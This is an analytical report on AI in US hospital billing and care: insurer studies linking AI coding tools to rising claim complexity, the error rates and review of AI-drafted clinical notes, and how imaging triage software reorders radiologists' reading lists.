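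### More anaemia codes in maternity wards

The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA) is the national federation of Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers, which pay many of the bills in question. In March 2026 it published its first detailed analysis, *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026). The study covered hospital stays between April 2022 and March 2025 by patients with commercial insurance from participating Blue Cross plans. It included only DRGs with severity tiers and classified a stay as complex if its DRG indicated a CC or an MCC.

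In the tenth of hospitals with the fastest growth, the complex share rose from 46.8% to 59.8% over the three years, compared with a rise from 51.2% to 55.4% in the other hospitals. These endpoints exaggerate the change because they compare a spring quarter with a winter one, and at the other hospitals the share rises every winter and falls back in spring. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2025, the share rose 9.5 points at the fast-growing hospitals and 2.0 points at the rest, which is still a large gap.

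The researchers also looked at births to see whether care had changed too. They counted maternity admissions with a D62 code, which in this setting usually means anaemia after heavy bleeding. They also counted those with a blood transfusion, which claims data record reliably. They regrouped the hospitals for this test, defining the high-growth group as those where the share of maternity admissions with the anaemia code had grown by at least 30%.

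| Share of maternity admissions | April–June 2022 | January–March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| High-growth hospitals: anaemia code | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| High-growth hospitals: transfusion | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Other hospitals: anaemia code | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Other hospitals: transfusion | 1.1% | 1.1% |

In the high-growth hospitals, the transfusion rate rose by half while anaemia codes tripled, although Wennberg and colleagues describe the transfusion rates as flat. For every 1,000 admissions, these hospitals diagnosed anaemia in 83 more women and transfused four more. Across all the hospitals, the share of admissions with the code rose from 6.8% to 9.3%. Given the two groups' figures, that means the high-growth hospitals had a little over a quarter of the admissions.

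One Blue Cross plan also checked charts at a single hospital system, one of the largest outliers nationally. The system's use of the anaemia code rose from 2.9% of maternity admissions in 2022 to 23.5% in 2024. The plan's reviewers, who included an obstetrician, found that under 20% of the cases they checked met established clinical criteria. If those charts were typical, the diagnosis was valid in fewer than five of every 100 maternity admissions in 2024, but the system billed for it in 23 or 24.

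This audit is the brief's most direct evidence of upcoding because it compares the codes with the charts, but it is narrow. The plan had money at stake and chose an extreme case, and the brief doesn't give the number of charts or the criteria. The plan also didn't audit an ordinary hospital for comparison, so it is unclear how many anaemia codes elsewhere would have failed the same test.

The sums for maternity are small. Wennberg and colleagues estimate that the anaemia code added $22 million over the study period, though the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's public summary gives that amount for a single year. The researchers' broader estimate matters more. Inpatient costs per member rose about 9% between 2023 and 2024 in plans covering some 62 million people, and they attribute about a fifth of that increase, a little under two percentage points, to coding intensity without a matching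 increase in care.

To measure the effect of coding, the researchers calculated what the stays of 2024–2025 would have cost with the 2022–2023 mix of complex and simple stays, and subtracted this from the actual cost. This method removes the effect of price rises, but it counts every additional complex stay as a coding effect, even if the patient really was sicker. The "fifth" is therefore the cost of all growth in recorded complexity, and the part due to upcoding could be much smaller. The researchers compared codes with treatment for only one diagnosis, in maternity wards.

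### Bowel surgery and the $942 million estimate

BCBSA's second analysis came out in September 2026 and covers the period through the end of 2025. Common Dreams' *AI Battle Between Insurers and Hospitals Jacked Up Patient Prices* reports that the share of inpatient cases billed as medically complex rose from 37% at the start of 2023 to 40% at the end of 2025. BCBSA estimates this cost its plans an extra $942 million over two years. According to TechRadar's *Hospital AI use is causing medical bills to soar*, the estimate compares 2024 and 2025 with the year before.

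About $653 million of the total came from secondary diagnoses that moved stays into better-paid categories. Digital Trends' *There’s another reason to scoff at AI* reports more than 55,000 additional complex cases at about $11,800 each, which is close to the difference between the two lower tiers in the invented example. That money went to the hospitals, and patients weren't each billed $11,800, though some may have paid more in coinsurance.

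BCBSA's example this time was major bowel surgery, where anaemia is again one of the added diagnoses. At the hospitals with the fastest coding growth, more bowel operations counted as complex. Yet intensive-care use, transfusions, repeat operations and lengths of stay were similar or lower, Digital Trends reports. These four measures of care are stronger evidence than one alone, and they make it unlikely that these hospitals suddenly had many more seriously ill patients.

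They are less useful for detecting small changes. Suppose the complex share of bowel operations rises by ten percentage points and every new diagnosis is real. By the official test for a CC, three-quarters of those extra patients should stay at least a day longer, which raises the average stay by at least 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075 days, or just under two hours. Ordinary changes in how quickly surgeons send patients home could easily hide an increase that small. Mild anaemia also seldom leads to intensive care or a second operation.

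According to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026), BCBSA explains AI's role by saying that software can easily find many of these diagnoses because a single laboratory value can suggest each one. This is plausible, since a program can check every blood result on every chart, while a coder with dozens of documents to read may miss one. But coding rules don't allow a hospital to bill a diagnosis from a laboratory value alone, so a clinician still has to record it. A tool that finds a low haemoglobin will therefore often prompt a question to the physician, called a query, and the physician's answer determines the code.

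### What a flat transfusion rate can show

Hospitals object that transfusion is too narrow a test of treatment. RACmonitor explains that under the official coding guidelines, a secondary diagnosis is reportable if it requires clinical evaluation, treatment, diagnostic procedures, a longer stay, or more nursing care or monitoring. Doctors first manage heavy bleeding after birth with fluids and drugs that make the womb contract, and the patient may never need a transfusion. The transfusion measure also doesn't count iron, a common treatment for milder anaemia.

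The insurers' own figures support this objection. At the hospitals with little growth, 8.2% of maternity admissions had the anaemia code and 1.1% had a transfusion, so most women with the diagnosis did not get a transfusion there either. BCBSA can't treat a missing transfusion as proof of a false code unless it also rejects most of the anaemia codes at those hospitals.

A change over time is more informative. If women had started to bleed more heavily, transfusions should have risen roughly in step with diagnoses. They didn't, so the high-growth hospitals were almost certainly attaching the code to patients who would not have had it in 2022. Transfusion counts can't show whether those patients had real but mild anaemia or an unremarkable drop in haemoglobin after an ordinary birth. The guidelines allow a hospital to report mild anaemia if someone monitored or treated it.

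Ericson's own practice offers a test that might separate justified queries from excessive ones. Before asking a physician about anaemia, she looks for monitoring or treatment beyond the usual. She wouldn't ask because of a routine daily blood count, or because of blood loss that the surgeon had dealt with during the operation. She also concedes that some consulting companies have "pushed the boundaries" and that some hospitals may report the diagnosis too often. A tool that prompts for anaemia at every low haemoglobin reading would often break her rule, but neither Blue Cross analysis describes how any hospital had set up its tools.

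Bills can also rise without more care even if every code is correct. The payment for a tier reflects what its patients cost to treat when the weight was set. If hospitals start reporting milder cases that qualify for the tier, payers pay the old price for cheaper patients until the weights or contracts change. Payers have a legitimate complaint, but it is about the payment system, and fining hospitals for false codes would not resolve it.

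### What connects the increase to AI

Neither analysis compares hospitals that used AI with hospitals that didn't. Wennberg and colleagues grouped hospitals by how fast their codes had grown, and the September analysis also singles out the hospitals with the fastest growth. In the anaemia table, the codes rose by 8.3 points in one group and 0.3 in the other. The 8.0-point difference can't be treated as the effect of AI, because the researchers chose the groups by the outcome. Hospitals picked for rapid growth will show rapid growth whatever caused it, whether AI, a new consultant, a documentation campaign or a change of management.

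Wennberg and colleagues rely instead on timing, surveys and press releases. The timing fits their argument poorly. They treat 2022–2023 as a baseline before significant AI adoption, yet 7.4 of the 13 points of growth at the fast-growing hospitals came before 2024. Growth didn't speed up afterwards. The complex share at these hospitals rose by 4.3 points in the year to the last quarter of 2023 and by 4.2 points in the following year. Some of them may have bought AI tools early, but this can't be checked without purchase dates.

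Coding intensity was also rising long before generative AI. The brief cites a study in *JAMA Network Open* that found more stays with complications between 2012 and 2016, with higher payments and no matching increase in the severity of disease, and a finding by the US health department's inspector general of a trend towards more expensive Medicare stays between 2014 and 2019. People did the coding in those years, with at most some computer assistance. Wennberg and colleagues argue that AI changes the "scale and speed" of the problem. It may, but their quarterly figures don't show an acceleration.

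For AI adoption they cite, among other surveys, the autumn 2024 survey of 43 health systems, and say 45% were testing or had fully deployed "autonomous coding". That figure seems to cover all deployed AI for medical coding, whether or not people review the codes. The press releases also cover very different products. Some are about AI scribes. Others are about CodaMetrix, whose best-documented deployments are in radiology and pathology, where the codes determine payment for individual services and don't set a DRG. Others are about SmarterDx, which searches inpatient charts for missed diagnoses before the bill goes out.

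The press releases are still good evidence that such tools raise revenue, because vendors advertise the increases. SmarterDx claims $5.3 million a year in new revenue at the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences and $11.3 million at McLaren Health Care. Arintra claims a 5.1% revenue increase at Mercyhealth. Ambience, which sells an AI scribe, claims a 4% increase in coding complexity at John Muir Health. Vendors have a reason to exaggerate these gains, but their customers evidently want them. Insurers and vendors therefore agree that the software can increase what hospitals earn, but disagree about whether the earlier bills were too low.

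Software that codes without human review probably contributed little to the inpatient increase. AKASA announced unreviewed coding of inpatient stays only in October 2026, after both study periods had ended, and Solventum has yet to release its version. If AI did raise the complexity of inpatient bills before then, it mostly did so through more complete notes and prompts that people accepted. The Blue Cross figures are a warning about what might happen when hospitals remove the reviewer, but they don't measure it. They also show that human involvement doesn't always prevent doubtful codes, especially when the person's employer profits from them.

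The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA) makes stronger claims in its publicity than in its brief. Its press release for the March research, *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher Health Care Costs*, gives a national estimate of about $2.3 billion that "may be tied to" AI-enabled coding, made up of $663 million in inpatient spending and at least $1.67 billion in outpatient spending. Neither figure appears in the brief, which covers only inpatient stays, and the release doesn't explain how they were calculated.

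Some coverage dropped the remaining caution. HFMA (2026) reported that, according to the research, AI-enabled coding "drove" the $2.3 billion. PYMNTS's *Algorithms Now Argue Over Your Medical Bill* reported that anaemia codes rose at hospitals that had publicly disclosed their AI use. But the researchers had picked those hospitals for their growth in anaemia codes, and the brief cites press releases only as examples of hospitals that bought such tools.

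BCBSA's own clinical chief, Razia Hashmi, is more careful. In *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* (Muoio, 2026), she asks why one of two similar hospitals with similar patients would diverge from the other. She allowed for "an element of correct coding" but thought technology-enabled upcoding was more likely. Her question is a good one, but technology is only one possible answer.

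### How hospitals and vendors explain it

The American Hospital Association attributes the trend mainly to sicker patients. In its August 2026 fact sheet, it points to an ageing population, more chronic disease, and the move of simpler treatment to outpatient clinics, which leaves the harder cases in hospital. It also notes that changes to coding guidelines have produced more specific and more severe codes. As evidence, it cites a 5% rise in the case-mix index between 2019 and 2024, and calls the index a standard measure of how sick patients are.

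The case-mix index is weak evidence here because it is the average DRG weight of a hospital's patients, and the DRGs come from the codes, so upcoding would raise it too. The other explanations are reasonable in general and may account for much of the slow increase at the ordinary nine-tenths of hospitals, but they don't fit the maternity figures. Ageing among Medicare patients can't explain anaemia codes in commercially insured mothers, and too few births have moved to outpatient clinics to change these numbers. An ageing population would also affect neighbouring hospitals similarly. Ericson's suggestion that safety campaigns have made staff more alert to bleeding after birth fits better, although such campaigns should have reached most hospitals.

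Vendors, by contrast, insist that their tools correct years of under-documentation (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). A provider expert similarly told HFMA that the increase reflects more accurate records rather than upcoding. Coding omissions are real, as Corti's finding about suicide attempts in Danish records suggests. A hospital that failed to record genuine complications was underpaid, and a tool that finds them will raise its bills for good reason.

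Under-documentation could explain the early part of the increase. The high-growth hospitals began with anaemia codes on 4.0% of maternity admissions, about half the rate elsewhere, so some catching up was to be expected. But their rate then rose past the other hospitals' rate of about 8% and reached 12.3%. In the wider comparison, the fast-growing hospitals overtook the others in the share of complex stays in late 2023 and were 4.4 points ahead by early 2025. Under-documentation can explain the whole increase only if the other hospitals are still missing many diagnoses. That is possible, but the one published audit is evidence against it.

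Insurers also have a financial interest in coding. The American Hospital Association accuses some of them of cutting payments automatically without reading the records, and says insurers describe their members as sicker when their own payments depend on it. The second complaint has some basis. HHS OIG, the health department's inspector general, sampled 271 high-risk cases from Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Alabama, which Medicare pays more for sicker members, and found that records failed to support the codes in 247 of them. Severity codes seem to rise wherever they increase someone's income, and generative AI wasn't needed here, since the codes were for 2018 and 2019.

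### A comparison that would settle the question

For a proper test, researchers would first need to know when each hospital switched on each tool, and whether the tool wrote notes, prompted staff or billed without review. They could then compare the change in coding at hospitals that had just adopted a tool with the change over the same months at similar hospitals that adopted it later. Ideally, a large health system would introduce the tool to its hospitals in random order, so that a hospital's interest in revenue did not affect how early it adopted the tool.

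Insurance claims alone would show whether the tool raised bills. To find out whether the higher bills were justified, independent clinicians would have to review a random sample of charts from before and after the launch, without knowing which were which. They would need the laboratory results and treatment records as well as the notes, because an AI scribe may have changed the notes. The review's results would differ depending on which of the three explanations was right.

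| Explanation | Patients who have the condition, according to reviewers | Real diagnoses left off the bill | Billed diagnoses without support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sicker patients | More | Little change | Little change |
| Better recording | Little change | Fewer | Little change |
| Upcoding | Little change | Little change | More |

All three could be happening at once, and a large enough sample would show how much each contributes. The Blue Cross plan's audit counted only unsupported diagnoses, at one hospital system and after the increase. It couldn't have found missed diagnoses because it examined only patients who already had the code.

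A hospital can run a simpler test on software that bills without review. The software and the hospital's coders code the same inpatient charts separately, as Geisinger did with emergency visits before launch, and independent reviewers decide the correct DRG wherever the two differ. Suppose the software gets the DRG wrong on 100 of 1,000 stays, and each error changes the payment by $12,000. If 50 errors raise the payment and 50 lower it, they cancel out, but if 80 raise it and 20 lower it, the payer loses $720,000. Accuracy is 90% in both cases. AKASA has already paid for, or at least publicized, a blinded comparison of its inpatient software with expert coders, so it could probably publish now how many errors raised the payment and how many lowered it.

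## How AI scribes write clinical notes, and what the clinician's signature checks

Coders and coding software treat the signed clinical note as true. In many clinics a program now writes the first draft of that note, and the clinician who signs it is often the only person who can tell whether it matches the visit. The bill's reliability therefore depends partly on how carefully clinicians read the draft before they sign it.

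### From conversation to signed note

An AI scribe starts with a recording, usually made on a phone in the consulting room. *Beyond human ears* points out that the recording can't capture body language or visible distress. It captures an examination finding only if someone says it aloud. Family physicians in *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* had adapted to these limits by phrasing some remarks for the patient and the scribe at once.

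Speech recognition then turns the sound into text, and the typical error is a misheard word. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a clinic where the software transcribed the stomach drug pantoprazole as "plantenzorg", Dutch for plant care, and the heart drug nebivolol as a sentence meaning that the patient reported no fun. A reader will notice mistakes like these, but a plausible wrong dose is much easier to miss.

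When a visit uses an interpreter, the scribe can also copy the interpreter's mistakes into the note. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two products in simulated visits. Of 20 interpreter errors, one product copied 11 into the note and the other copied 12. They repeated nearly all the errors made in interpreting the patient but few of those made in interpreting the clinician, probably because they also captured the clinician's own words.

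The software also has to work out who said what, a step called speaker separation or diarization. Mistakes here attribute a true statement to the wrong person. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports that physicians at UC Davis Health found a draft that listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's.

A language model then writes the note, usually in sections for the history, the examination, the results, and the assessment and plan. The model selects and rephrases, so it can omit details or add new ones. One UC Davis draft omitted a patient's account of weight loss, fatigue and a change of medication. When a patient in the cardiology clinic described a history of cancer, the draft included the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy".

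The model can also record an examination that nobody carried out. Fox, Markham and colleagues (*One note in three*, 2026) ran the same consultations through three commercial scribes, and two of the scribes recorded physical findings in notes of telephone calls. In one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient but couldn't. The note still described the rash under physical examination. The model had apparently moved the patient's description there, and a later reader would take it for something a clinician had seen.

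The clinician then edits the draft and signs it. Most scribes can't look up the patient's existing chart, so the clinician has to catch even a misspelled name or an outdated prescription. The signed note goes to the coder or the coding software.

### Why a note is harder to mark than a code

A written rule determines whether 71046 is the right code for a chest X-ray, but no such rule exists for a clinical note. Two good physicians can write different notes about the same visit, one mentioning the patient's worries about work and the other leaving them out, without either being wrong. An omission is an error only if the missing detail belonged in the note, and people disagree about what belongs. Physicians in the UC Davis survey reported whether a draft omitted anything they would have included, so the standard for each draft was that physician's own habits.

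A reader may question an odd sentence in a note, but nothing in the text shows that a symptom was left out. Finding the omission requires a recording or a good memory of the visit. GAO warns that some tools don't store recordings or transcripts, which limits independent checks. If the vendor deletes them, the only evidence of what was said may be the memories of the people in the room.

Fox and colleagues measured how much the number of errors found in clinical notes depends on how strictly the notes are judged. An AI model first searched the notes for possible errors, and two AI models then tried to refute each one. For a fifth of the notes, the researchers repeated the review with the same model and evidence but changed the instruction. The review upheld 9.3% of the proposed errors under the strict instruction and 79.0% under the lenient one. Depending on the instruction, between 28% and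 97% of these notes were judged to contain at least one error.

Human reviewers also disagree about the quality of notes. Fox and colleagues cite a study of 220 emergency-department notes, each rated twice on a common quality scale, in which the correlation between raters was only 0.07. A scribe's error rate, whether reported by a vendor or a critic, therefore means little without the standard used to count errors.

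### How many drafts contain errors

The UC Davis pilot is one of the few to count errors in AI-drafted notes from real visits. In July and August 2024, 31 volunteer physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and graded 356 of the drafts it wrote for them, usually on the same day as the visit. They rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. In the table, serious errors are those rated 4 or 5.

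| Type of error | Drafts affected | Drafts with a serious error of this type |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 (2.0%) |
| Invention | 41 (11.5%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| Real information wrongly included or attributed | 33 (9.3%) | 5 (1.4%) |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 (0.6%) |

Inventions were less common than omissions but about twice as likely to be serious. The serious errors included a false statement that the patient had diabetes and an unplanned instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain. In all, 19 drafts (5.3%) had at least one serious error. If the sample was typical, the scribe produced about 400 such drafts in two months.

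The true rate could be higher, because a physician can't report that a note omits a detail she has also forgotten. The graders were also early adopters, and most graded fewer notes than the hospital asked for. But the software is two years old, and current products may do better.

Fox and colleagues tested scribes in June and August 2026, using 565 notes from 142 recorded or scripted consultations, none with real patients. Under the strict standard, 31.3% of the notes had at least one error. Some of the errors were invented names or dates, which a scribe linked to the hospital's records might have got right. Excluding those errors, the rate was 24.8%. Omissions affected 15.4% of notes, close to the UC Davis figure.

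AI models did most of this marking, but clinicians checked samples of it. A physician on the team agreed that 20 of the 21 errors in one sample were errors, and an outside clinician agreed with all 12 in another. The team's physician also thought nine errors that the AI reviewers had rejected were real, so 31.3% may be too low. Fox works at a company, Composo, but the study didn't test any of its authors' products.

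Some published rates look much lower because they are per sentence rather than per note. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor-affiliated study by Asgari and colleagues in which doctors found invented information in 1.47% of note sentences. If such errors were independent, a 30-sentence note would have a 36% chance of containing at least one.

Notes written by people contain errors too. In a comparison by a vendor's staff, which Fox and colleagues also cite, reviewers reported made-up information in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. A separate study tested 11 AI scribes and 18 human note-takers on five standard cases, and blinded raters scored the AI notes lower in every category. Unedited AI drafts are probably somewhat worse than carefully written human notes. But a busy clinician may not write that carefully at the end of the day, and the finished AI note also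 includes the clinician's corrections.

### What the randomized trials measured

Three randomized trials published in 2025 and 2026 tested whether AI scribes help clinicians. They provide better evidence on time and burnout than on note accuracy.

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), that ran for two months from November 2024. It assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, to its rival Nabla, or to their usual way of working. Physicians using Nabla reduced their time on notes by 9.5% compared with the control group. Those using DAX reduced theirs by 1.7%, which could easily have been chance. EMARKETER's *AI scribes raise ROI questions after minimal time saved in study* puts the savings at 23 seconds per note with Nabla and 5 seconds with DAX.

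These averages understate how much time a scribe can save when a physician uses it. The physicians with Nabla turned it on in only 29.5% of visits. If the 23-second saving is an average over all their notes, and all of it came from those visits, the scribe saved nearly 80 seconds on each note it drafted. But the physicians chose when to use it and may have picked the visits that suited it best.

Physicians' burnout and workload scores improved modestly with both products, but the physicians knew whether they had a scribe, which can influence survey answers. On a five-point scale, they reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", which is an impression and can't be converted into an error rate. The trial recorded one mild adverse event.

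The University of Wisconsin trial found a larger saving. In *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026), 66 practitioners received a scribe made by Abridge in three randomly ordered waves, and those still waiting served as the comparison group. Time in notes fell by 0.34 hours, about 20 minutes, per eight-hour day, with the most extreme 0.5% of observations excluded. The median practitioner used the scribe for 71% of notes, and this heavier use may explain part of the difference from UCLA.

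In the Wisconsin trial, the share of practitioners with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%. The other main measure, professional fulfilment, didn't improve significantly, according to Consultant360. The hospital and a federal grant paid for the study, with no money from Abridge.

*Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at Duke University in which 160 volunteer clinicians tried two products in random order. One product saved about three minutes more per day than the other. Burnout scores fell with both, but every clinician had a scribe, so the trial can't separate the scribes' effect from other changes over the same months. Neither product meaningfully changed "pajama time", the time clinicians spend on records in the evening.

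Larger studies without random assignment also found modest savings. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* cites a comparison of 8,581 clinicians at five centres, in which adopting a scribe was associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation per eight scheduled hours. In emergency departments, AI scribes saved 1.6 minutes per note and human scribes saved 3.3, according to MGRI Blog's *Ambient AI Scribes and Human Scribes Reduce Emergency Physician Documentation Burden*. Sucharitrak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States*, cites a study of several health systems in which burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%. That study, *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (2025), had no control group, and at least one author listed an affiliation with Abridge.

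The Wisconsin team scored the quality of 7,966 notes, apparently with a language model as the judge. The mean accuracy score was 4.44 out of 5. That is reassuring about the typical note, but a few notes could still be dangerous despite a good average, and at UC Davis about one draft in 20 contained serious errors. Afshar and Baumann also warn that the vendor can update the software without notice, so the scribe may behave differently in week 15 than it did in week 2. They checked for sudden changes on a rolling two-week basis.

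### What clinicians change before they sign

Clinicians do correct facts in AI-drafted notes. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the drafts and final versions of 200 notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. Of the 713 edited passages, 40.0% involved tests, procedures or orders, 30.3% symptoms, 27.3% medications and 25.9% diagnoses. In one note, the clinician changed the dose of an epilepsy drug from "one pump" to 500 mg. Edits to tone or terminology were much less common.

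This is good evidence that somebody read those notes closely. But the researchers sampled only notes that clinicians had edited and had no recordings, so they couldn't count the errors that clinicians missed.

Many drafts also sounded too certain. Clinicians changed "due to" to "likely due to", and one replaced a firm diagnosis of dermatomyositis, a muscle and skin disease, with a suspected drug reaction after a negative test. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that edits added hedging more often than they removed it. Hedging affects billing because coders can't code a "likely" diagnosis as a disease for an outpatient visit. If a draft leaves out "likely" and nobody puts it back, the suspected disease becomes billable.

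The amount of editing varies widely. In the 960 UC Davis notes with data, physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes untouched. One physician changed an average of 1.9% of the words and another 69.3%. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) also found a small group of clinicians who edited very little and another group who edited heavily.

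A physician may have checked an untouched note and found nothing to change. The UC Davis physicians found nothing wrong with 68% of the drafts they graded, so all the untouched notes could have been fine. When a draft is perfect, the record is the same whether the physician read it carefully or signed it unread. The spread between physicians, from 2% to 69%, is more worrying. Specialty and personal style explain some of it, but a range that wide suggests that physicians also differ in how closely they check.

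In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, clinicians reviewing 248 notes added a median of 50 words and deleted a median of zero. Adding words can repair an omission, but an invented sentence has to be deleted or rewritten. The scribe may have invented very little, or clinicians may have filled the gaps they noticed and accepted the existing text.

Measurements of review time come mostly from small studies. In *Evaluating Patient and Professional Satisfaction and Documentation Time Reduction*, reviewing the draft took 15.2% as long as the consultation, or a little over two minutes for a 15-minute visit. *For the record*, a review of the evidence, reports a mean review time of 4.5 minutes per draft in simulations. Clinicians in these studies evidently spent time reviewing the drafts before signing them, but they knew that researchers were timing them.

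*For the record* also cites the most encouraging result on checking, in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. That result may not apply to AI scribes, because older speech-recognition software mostly typed what the clinician had dictated. A misheard word often looked odd, but a sentence invented by a language model can read as well as a true one.

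I think the clinician's signature provides real oversight, but it is too uneven for a hospital to rely on alone. It probably works well for catching a wrong dose or a test the clinician never ordered, because she has just made those decisions. It is likely to be much weaker for catching a missing symptom or an unremarkable examination finding. If a clinician signs without reading the note, the scribe has worked autonomously on that visit, whatever the hospital's policy requires.

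The key missing figure is the share of errors that remain after clinicians sign the notes. Suppose 5.3% of drafts contain a serious error, as at UC Davis. If clinicians correct nine in ten of those drafts, 53 of every 10,000 signed notes still contain a serious error. If they correct six in ten, 212 do. A hospital could estimate the share by keeping a random sample of recordings, with patients' consent, and comparing them with the drafts and signed notes.

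Better training might also help. Guo and colleagues recommend a fixed checking routine that covers identities, medication doses, tests and the certainty of diagnoses. A health system that appears to be UC Davis later required an 11-minute video on workflow, compliance and best practices, according to *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting*. But thorough checking uses up some of the time the scribe saves. Sucharitrak argues that AI often replaces writing with checking. If so, the easiest way for clinicians to save more time is to check less.

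### An invented diagnosis on its way to a claim

Jay Anders, a physician and chief medical officer of Medicomp Systems, had a check-up with a doctor who used an AI scribe. The note from the visit listed atherosclerotic heart disease and a diabetic complication, according to Goar (2026), in *CDI's Battle Against AI Hallucinations, Context Errors*. Anders had never been diagnosed with heart disease, and nothing in his history explained the mention of diabetes. Goar doesn't report whether either condition appeared on a bill.

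In a hypothetical case, a doctor misses a similar error. A man on Medicare sees her about his stable high blood pressure. She renews his tablets, asks whether his feet ever feel numb (they don't), and orders a blood-sugar test to screen for diabetes. The scribe's draft lists "type 2 diabetes with neuropathy, stable" as a second condition. She checks the blood pressure and the prescription, which are both right, and signs the note.

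| | Correct record | Record with the invented diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions in the note | High blood pressure | High blood pressure; type 2 diabetes with neuropathy |
| Diagnosis codes | I10 (high blood pressure), Z13.1 (diabetes screening) | I10, E11.40 (type 2 diabetes with neuropathy) |
| Code for the visit | 99213 | 99214 |
| Payment for the visit (invented) | $90 | $130 |

The visit code changes because its level depends partly on the problems the doctor dealt with. One stable chronic illness counts as low complexity and two count as moderate. Renewing a prescription already counts as moderate risk, so the second illness is enough to raise the level.

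A human coder has no reason to object to the code E11.40. The note documents diabetes and a blood test that looks like monitoring, so the code follows from the rules for reporting a secondary diagnosis, which are much the same for a clinic visit as for a hospital stay.

Autonomous software would probably send the chart straight to billing. The diagnosis is common and the wording is clear, so the confidence score should be high. The audit trail would link the code to a real sentence in a signed note. The payer would then receive a claim with a diagnosis that fits the test, and pay it. If an auditor later asked for the note, it would support the bill.

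Another result from Wisconsin calls for caution for the same reason. Afshar and Baumann's team scored 6,110 notes from 0 to 10 on how well the documentation matched the final billing diagnoses. Notes written with the scribe averaged 6.87, and the others averaged 5.94. The scribe may well make notes easier to code from, but the invented diabetes would also count as a perfect match.

The doctor is still responsible for the claim. According to National Law Review, a provider may have to repay money for an unsupported claim however the note was written, and could be liable under the False Claims Act, the US law against defrauding the government, depending partly on what the provider knew. The patient could suffer more than the payer if another doctor relies on the diagnosis or copies it into later notes. Even a normal blood test result might not reveal the mistake, because the next doctor could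 take it to mean that the diabetes is well controlled.

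## How imaging triage reorders the reading list

Imaging triage changes only the order in which radiologists read scans, so a wrong flag delays readings but doesn't by itself cause a wrong diagnosis. The benefit is limited to earlier reports, which help patients only if someone acts on them.

### From image to flag

After a scan, the hospital's system sends a copy of the images to the triage software, which may run on a local server or in the cloud. A trained model gives the scan a score for each condition it covers. The software flags the scan if a score is above a threshold, which the maker has usually fixed in advance. The flag then moves the scan up the reading list or marks it as a priority.

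The consulting firm Innolitics describes how one FDA-cleared product prioritizes screening mammograms. A program at the clinic forwards the images over a secure connection, cloud software searches them for suspicious areas, and a results file returns to the image archive. The process takes 3.35 minutes on average. The product flags about 6.4% of mammograms, with a sensitivity of 84.4%.

Other set-ups are slower. Fracture software piloted in 2023 at SimonMed, an American chain of imaging centres, sent notices of priority cases three times a day, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2023). A fracture that just missed one notice could wait hours for the next.

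In the United States, these products have their own regulatory category. FDA's *Product Classification* defines triage and notification software as an aid that identifies or prioritizes time-sensitive scans for review by clinicians specified in advance. The radiologist still makes the diagnosis. The FDA created the category in February 2018 for a stroke-detection product and later wrote it into federal regulations as class II, the middle of three risk classes (FDA, 2020).

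*Radiological computer aided triage and notification software*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires makers to test the software's diagnostic accuracy and its "triage effectiveness", and to break down the results by factors such as disease stage and imaging equipment. Its example of effectiveness is a shorter time until a clinician reviews the flagged images, so a product can pass that test without getting any patient treated sooner.

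### Why most flags can be false

Urgent findings are rare on most reading lists, which keeps the positive predictive value of a flag low. Suppose 2% of scans show urgent disease, and the software has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%. Of 1,000 scans, 20 are urgent, and the software flags 18 of them. It also flags 98 of the other 980. The positive predictive value is

18 / (18 + 98) = 15.5%.

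About one in six flagged scans is urgent, and the other flags are false. Only one in 442 unflagged scans is urgent, so reading the flagged scans first is much better than reading all scans in order of arrival.

False positives add up as triage software checks for more conditions. SimonMed has begun using software that covers 26 findings on CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis, according to Business News This Week. If such software had a specificity of 99% for each finding, and its errors on different findings were independent, it would flag 23% of the scans that showed none of the 26 conditions.

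### How much time a flag saves

The saving depends on how long scans would otherwise wait. A simple model from queueing theory has one radiologist, scans that arrive at random and an average reading time of one unit. The radiologist is busy for a share ρ of the time, and the software flags a share f of the scans. The radiologist reads flagged scans first, breaking off from an unflagged scan if necessary. The average time from a scan's arrival to the end of its reading is then:

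- without triage: 1 / (1 − ρ)
- flagged scans: 1 / (1 − fρ)
- unflagged scans: 1 / [(1 − fρ)(1 − ρ)]

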